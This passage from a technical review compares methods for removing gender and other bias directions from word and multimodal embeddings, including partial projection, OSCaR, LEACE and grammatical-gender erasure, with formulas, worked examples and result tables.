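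The effect of partial projection also depends on the length of the vectors. A vector of length 1 with a component of 0.3 along the bias direction keeps about 40% of that component. If two such words have a similarity of 0.2, full projection lowers it to 0.121 and partial projection to 0.135, so partial projection still makes about four fifths of the change. A vector of length 5 keeps almost none of its component. Dev and Phillips advise against rescaling vectors to length 1, which may explain why their partial and full projections scored almost the same on analogies (0.569 and 0.565, against 0.623 originally).

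Dev and Phillips compiled a list of 1,000 frequent words with no obvious gender, much like a neutral control list. They used it only to choose σ and did not report how far the words moved.

*On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) compares removing the gender direction with removing random directions, a baseline that most debiasing studies lack. The test uses a system that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor rules out that a woman bought one, so the right answer is "neutral". Removing the he–she direction from GloVe raised the share of neutral answers by 32%, while removing random directions raised it by only 3% on average, so the improvement is specific to the gender direction. Accuracy on ordinary sentences did not fall (87.0% before, 87.2% after).

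### Warmth, competence and combined identities

Kocadag and colleagues applied these methods to people who belong to two groups at once. They paired gender words with race words to get more than 1,600 combined identities, and built a vector for each by either adding the two words' vectors or joining them end to end into a vector of 600 numbers. They derived the directions to remove from fifteen pairs of opposites for warmth (such as "genuine" and "fake") and fifteen for competence (such as "able" and "unable").

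One study compared linear and partial projection with subtraction, which subtracts the unit bias direction v from every word vector (w' = w − v). Subtraction is crude for control words because it gives a word with no component along v a component of −1.

Two tests measure what remains after debiasing. The Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) ranks the identities by their similarity to warmth and competence words before and after debiasing, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The Embedding Quality Test (EQT) is the share of analogies that the vectors complete with the expected word, its plural or a synonym. The figures below are averages over the two ways of combining identities.

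| Vectors | ECT: subtraction | ECT: linear | ECT: partial | EQT: subtraction | EQT: linear | EQT: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.9985 | 0.9985 | 0.9996 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| GloVe | 0.9986 | 0.9986 | 0.9993 | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.087 |
| ConceptNet | 0.9983 | 0.9982 | 0.9985 | 0.115 | 0.141 | 0.125 |

Partial projection has the highest ECT score with every set of vectors because it restores part of what linear projection removes, so fewer identities change rank. The gap is wider for single identities. For race words in word2vec, ECT was 0.936 after linear projection and 0.998 after partial projection.

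Being the most conservative method is only a partial success here, because unedited vectors would get a perfect score on both ECT and neighbour stability, and the study reports no score for the remaining bias. The EQT scores are also hard to judge because the result tables have no figures for the combined identities before debiasing.

A second problem with ECT is that Dev and Phillips invented it to measure something else. Their version compares a ranking of professions by similarity to male words with a ranking by similarity to female words, so a score near 1 means that the bias is gone. In Kocadag and colleagues' version, a score near 1 means that nothing has moved. For comparison, Kocadag and colleagues reprint earlier results by Omrani and colleagues. Those results include a score of 0.83 for unedited vectors, which is possible only under the older definition, so the two sets of scores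 are not comparable.

### Turning a direction instead of deleting it

Projection also removes gender from words whose meaning includes it. In an example from *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020), an inference system's confidence that "a matriarch sold a watch" implies "a woman sold a watch" dropped from 97% to 16% after projection.

Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification takes two directions that should be independent, such as gender and occupation. It changes word vectors only in the plane that contains both directions, leaving the other 298 dimensions of each 300-dimensional vector alone. It keeps one direction fixed and rotates the other until the two are at right angles. Words between them rotate proportionately. If the directions start 60 degrees apart, the moving one rotates by 30 degrees, and a word halfway between them rotates by 15.

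In their experiments, Dev and colleagues kept the occupation direction fixed and rotated the he–she direction. Words such as "woman" and "matriarch" presumably lie near the he–she direction and rotate together, so they would stay close to each other. A control word should move less under this rotation than under projection. A typical vector of length 1 has a component of about 0.08 in a random plane, and rotating that component by 15 degrees moves the vector by 0.02. Removing the vector's component along one random direction, as projection does, moves it by about 0.06.

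They tested retention with sentence pairs whose correct answer depends on gender. In about 47,000 pairs the second sentence follows from the first, and in about as many it contradicts the first. Higher scores in the table are better, except for WEAT, where lower is better. The last two columns give the average probability of the correct answer.

| GloVe vectors | WEAT, occupations | Neutral answers when gender is irrelevant | Second sentence follows | Second sentence contradicts |
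|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.768 | 29.6% | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| Linear projection | 0.618 | 39.7% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Hard debiasing | 0.241 | 32.7% | 66.8% | 54.4% |
| INLP | 0.495 | 53.9% | 74.8% | 62.4% |
| OSCaR | 0.235 | 41.4% | 84.5% | 74.7% |

Of the four methods, OSCaR kept the most gendered meaning. It was second at avoiding stereotyped answers, behind INLP, which removes many directions in turn. On a separate retention test that uses the WEAT formula with words such as "gentleman" and "matriarch", OSCaR was only 0.03 ahead of INLP. Scores from random word lists had a standard deviation of 0.33, so this lead means little.

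These results all concern words that are gendered by definition or by stereotype. The only evidence about the rest of the vocabulary is the system's F1 on ordinary sentence pairs, which fell from 87.3 to 86.9.

*VERB* (2021) points out that OSCaR also separates two concepts as wholes, so single words can keep their associations. The result depends on what the direction for the second concept captures. The occupation list in *VERB* has engineers, scientists, lawyers and bankers on one side and nurses, homemakers, maids and receptionists on the other. The main difference within such a list may be the stereotype itself. In that case, OSCaR would separate gender from the stereotype and leave other occupations largely uncorrected.

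### The smallest average change

*LEACE* (2023) approaches the problem as one of optimization: remove a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it, and change the vectors as little as possible. It proves that linear classifiers fail exactly when every group has the same average vector. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their averages, μ the average of all vectors, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. The best edit is then

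x' = x − δ · (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Every vector moves along δ, as in ordinary projection, but by a different distance, because Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the vectors spread widely. No other linear edit that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept has a smaller mean squared change.

That guarantee covers the average change, so LEACE can still move a particular word more than ordinary projection does. Suppose that the vectors have two uncorrelated dimensions and a mean of zero, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and that δ is (1, 1). Projection subtracts (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)δ from a word (x₁, x₂), and LEACE subtracts (0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)δ. The mean squared change is 2.5 for projection and 1.6 for LEACE. But a control word at (1, −1) is at right angles to δ, so projection leaves it unchanged, while LEACE moves it to (1.6, −0.4), a turn of 31 degrees.

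LEACE can change the vector for "clock" even if it has no component along the bias direction, as long as this lets other words' vectors change less. A researcher who wants to protect a few hundred control words would have to add them to the objective.

A debiasing method can preserve other meanings if someone names them in advance. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two directions with a cosine similarity of ρ. Deleting one by projection shrinks the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, so a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to gender would shrink to 60% when gender is deleted. A different linear map can delete the first direction and keep the second exactly, but it has to stretch some vectors by a factor of up to 1/√(1 − ρ²), or 1.67 in this example. Such a map could preserve word frequency, which Double-Hard Debias removes on purpose. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE,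 a method related to LEACE that preserves the link between the vectors and one chosen task.

The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that neural networks may still recover the concept. *LEACE* demonstrates the method on language models, for part-of-speech information and gender bias in BERT. Nobody seems to have checked what the method does to control words in a fixed embedding.

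### Images, and languages with grammatical gender

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, work with models that place pictures and captions in one vector space. They train a classifier to predict, say, gender from the vectors, delete the directions it relies on, and repeat. Then they put something neutral back. With the deleted directions as the rows of U, the final vector is

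x'' = x − UᵀUx + UᵀUx̄

where x̄ is the average vector of the pictures about which a classifier was least certain.

The restored part is the same for every picture, so it cannot recover the information that an individual picture lost. Adding it back improved accuracy at sorting photographs into 52 occupations by 0.3 to 1.3 points, with standard deviations of around 0.6. In a word embedding, the same step would add an equal amount to the dot product of every pair of words, including "clock" and "muslim".

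Zhao and colleagues checked for damage by testing attributes they had not targeted. Removing five gender directions cut a classifier's accuracy on gender from 94.7% to 67.7% and changed its accuracy on race and age by at most 0.2 points. Removing ten race directions cut accuracy on race from 71.4% to 19.1%, but it also cut accuracy on gender to 68.3% and on age from 60.2% to 47.5%. These tests are useful for detecting spillover between groups, but they don't measure changes to unrelated content such as furniture or weather.

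In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) address a case where the control words are the ones to change. "Clock" is neutral in English, but the Spanish word for it, "reloj", is masculine. Because "reloj" occurs with masculine articles and adjectives, its vector can lean male without any stereotype. Xiao and Li want to remove this lean from nouns for things while keeping the gender in pairs such as "actor" and "actriz".

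They collected nearly 6,000 such nouns in Spanish and as many in French, and took vectors from language models that compute them in context. Their best estimate of the grammatical direction is simply the average masculine noun minus the average feminine noun. They then scored each edit twice:

R = 1 − (gap between masculine and feminine nouns after) / (gap before)

P = (gap between male and female occupation words after) / (gap before)

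The final score is the harmonic mean of R and P, 2RP / (R + P). For BETO, a Spanish model, R was 0.980 and P was 0.921, which gives 0.95. For French, the same procedure kept only 76% to 78% of the legitimate gap between words such as "acteur" and "actrice".

The paper describes the gap in two ways. One description uses the deleted direction, but the gap would then be zero for every word and P could never reach 0.92. The other uses a separate direction for social gender, and only this one fits the reported scores.

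The harmonic mean fixes a weakness of neighbour overlap and ECT. An edit that changes nothing gets a final score of 0 because its R is 0, and an edit that erases all gender also gets 0 because its P is 0. Studies of fixed vectors could use the same formula, calculating R from stereotype words and P from human-attribute words such as "dinner".
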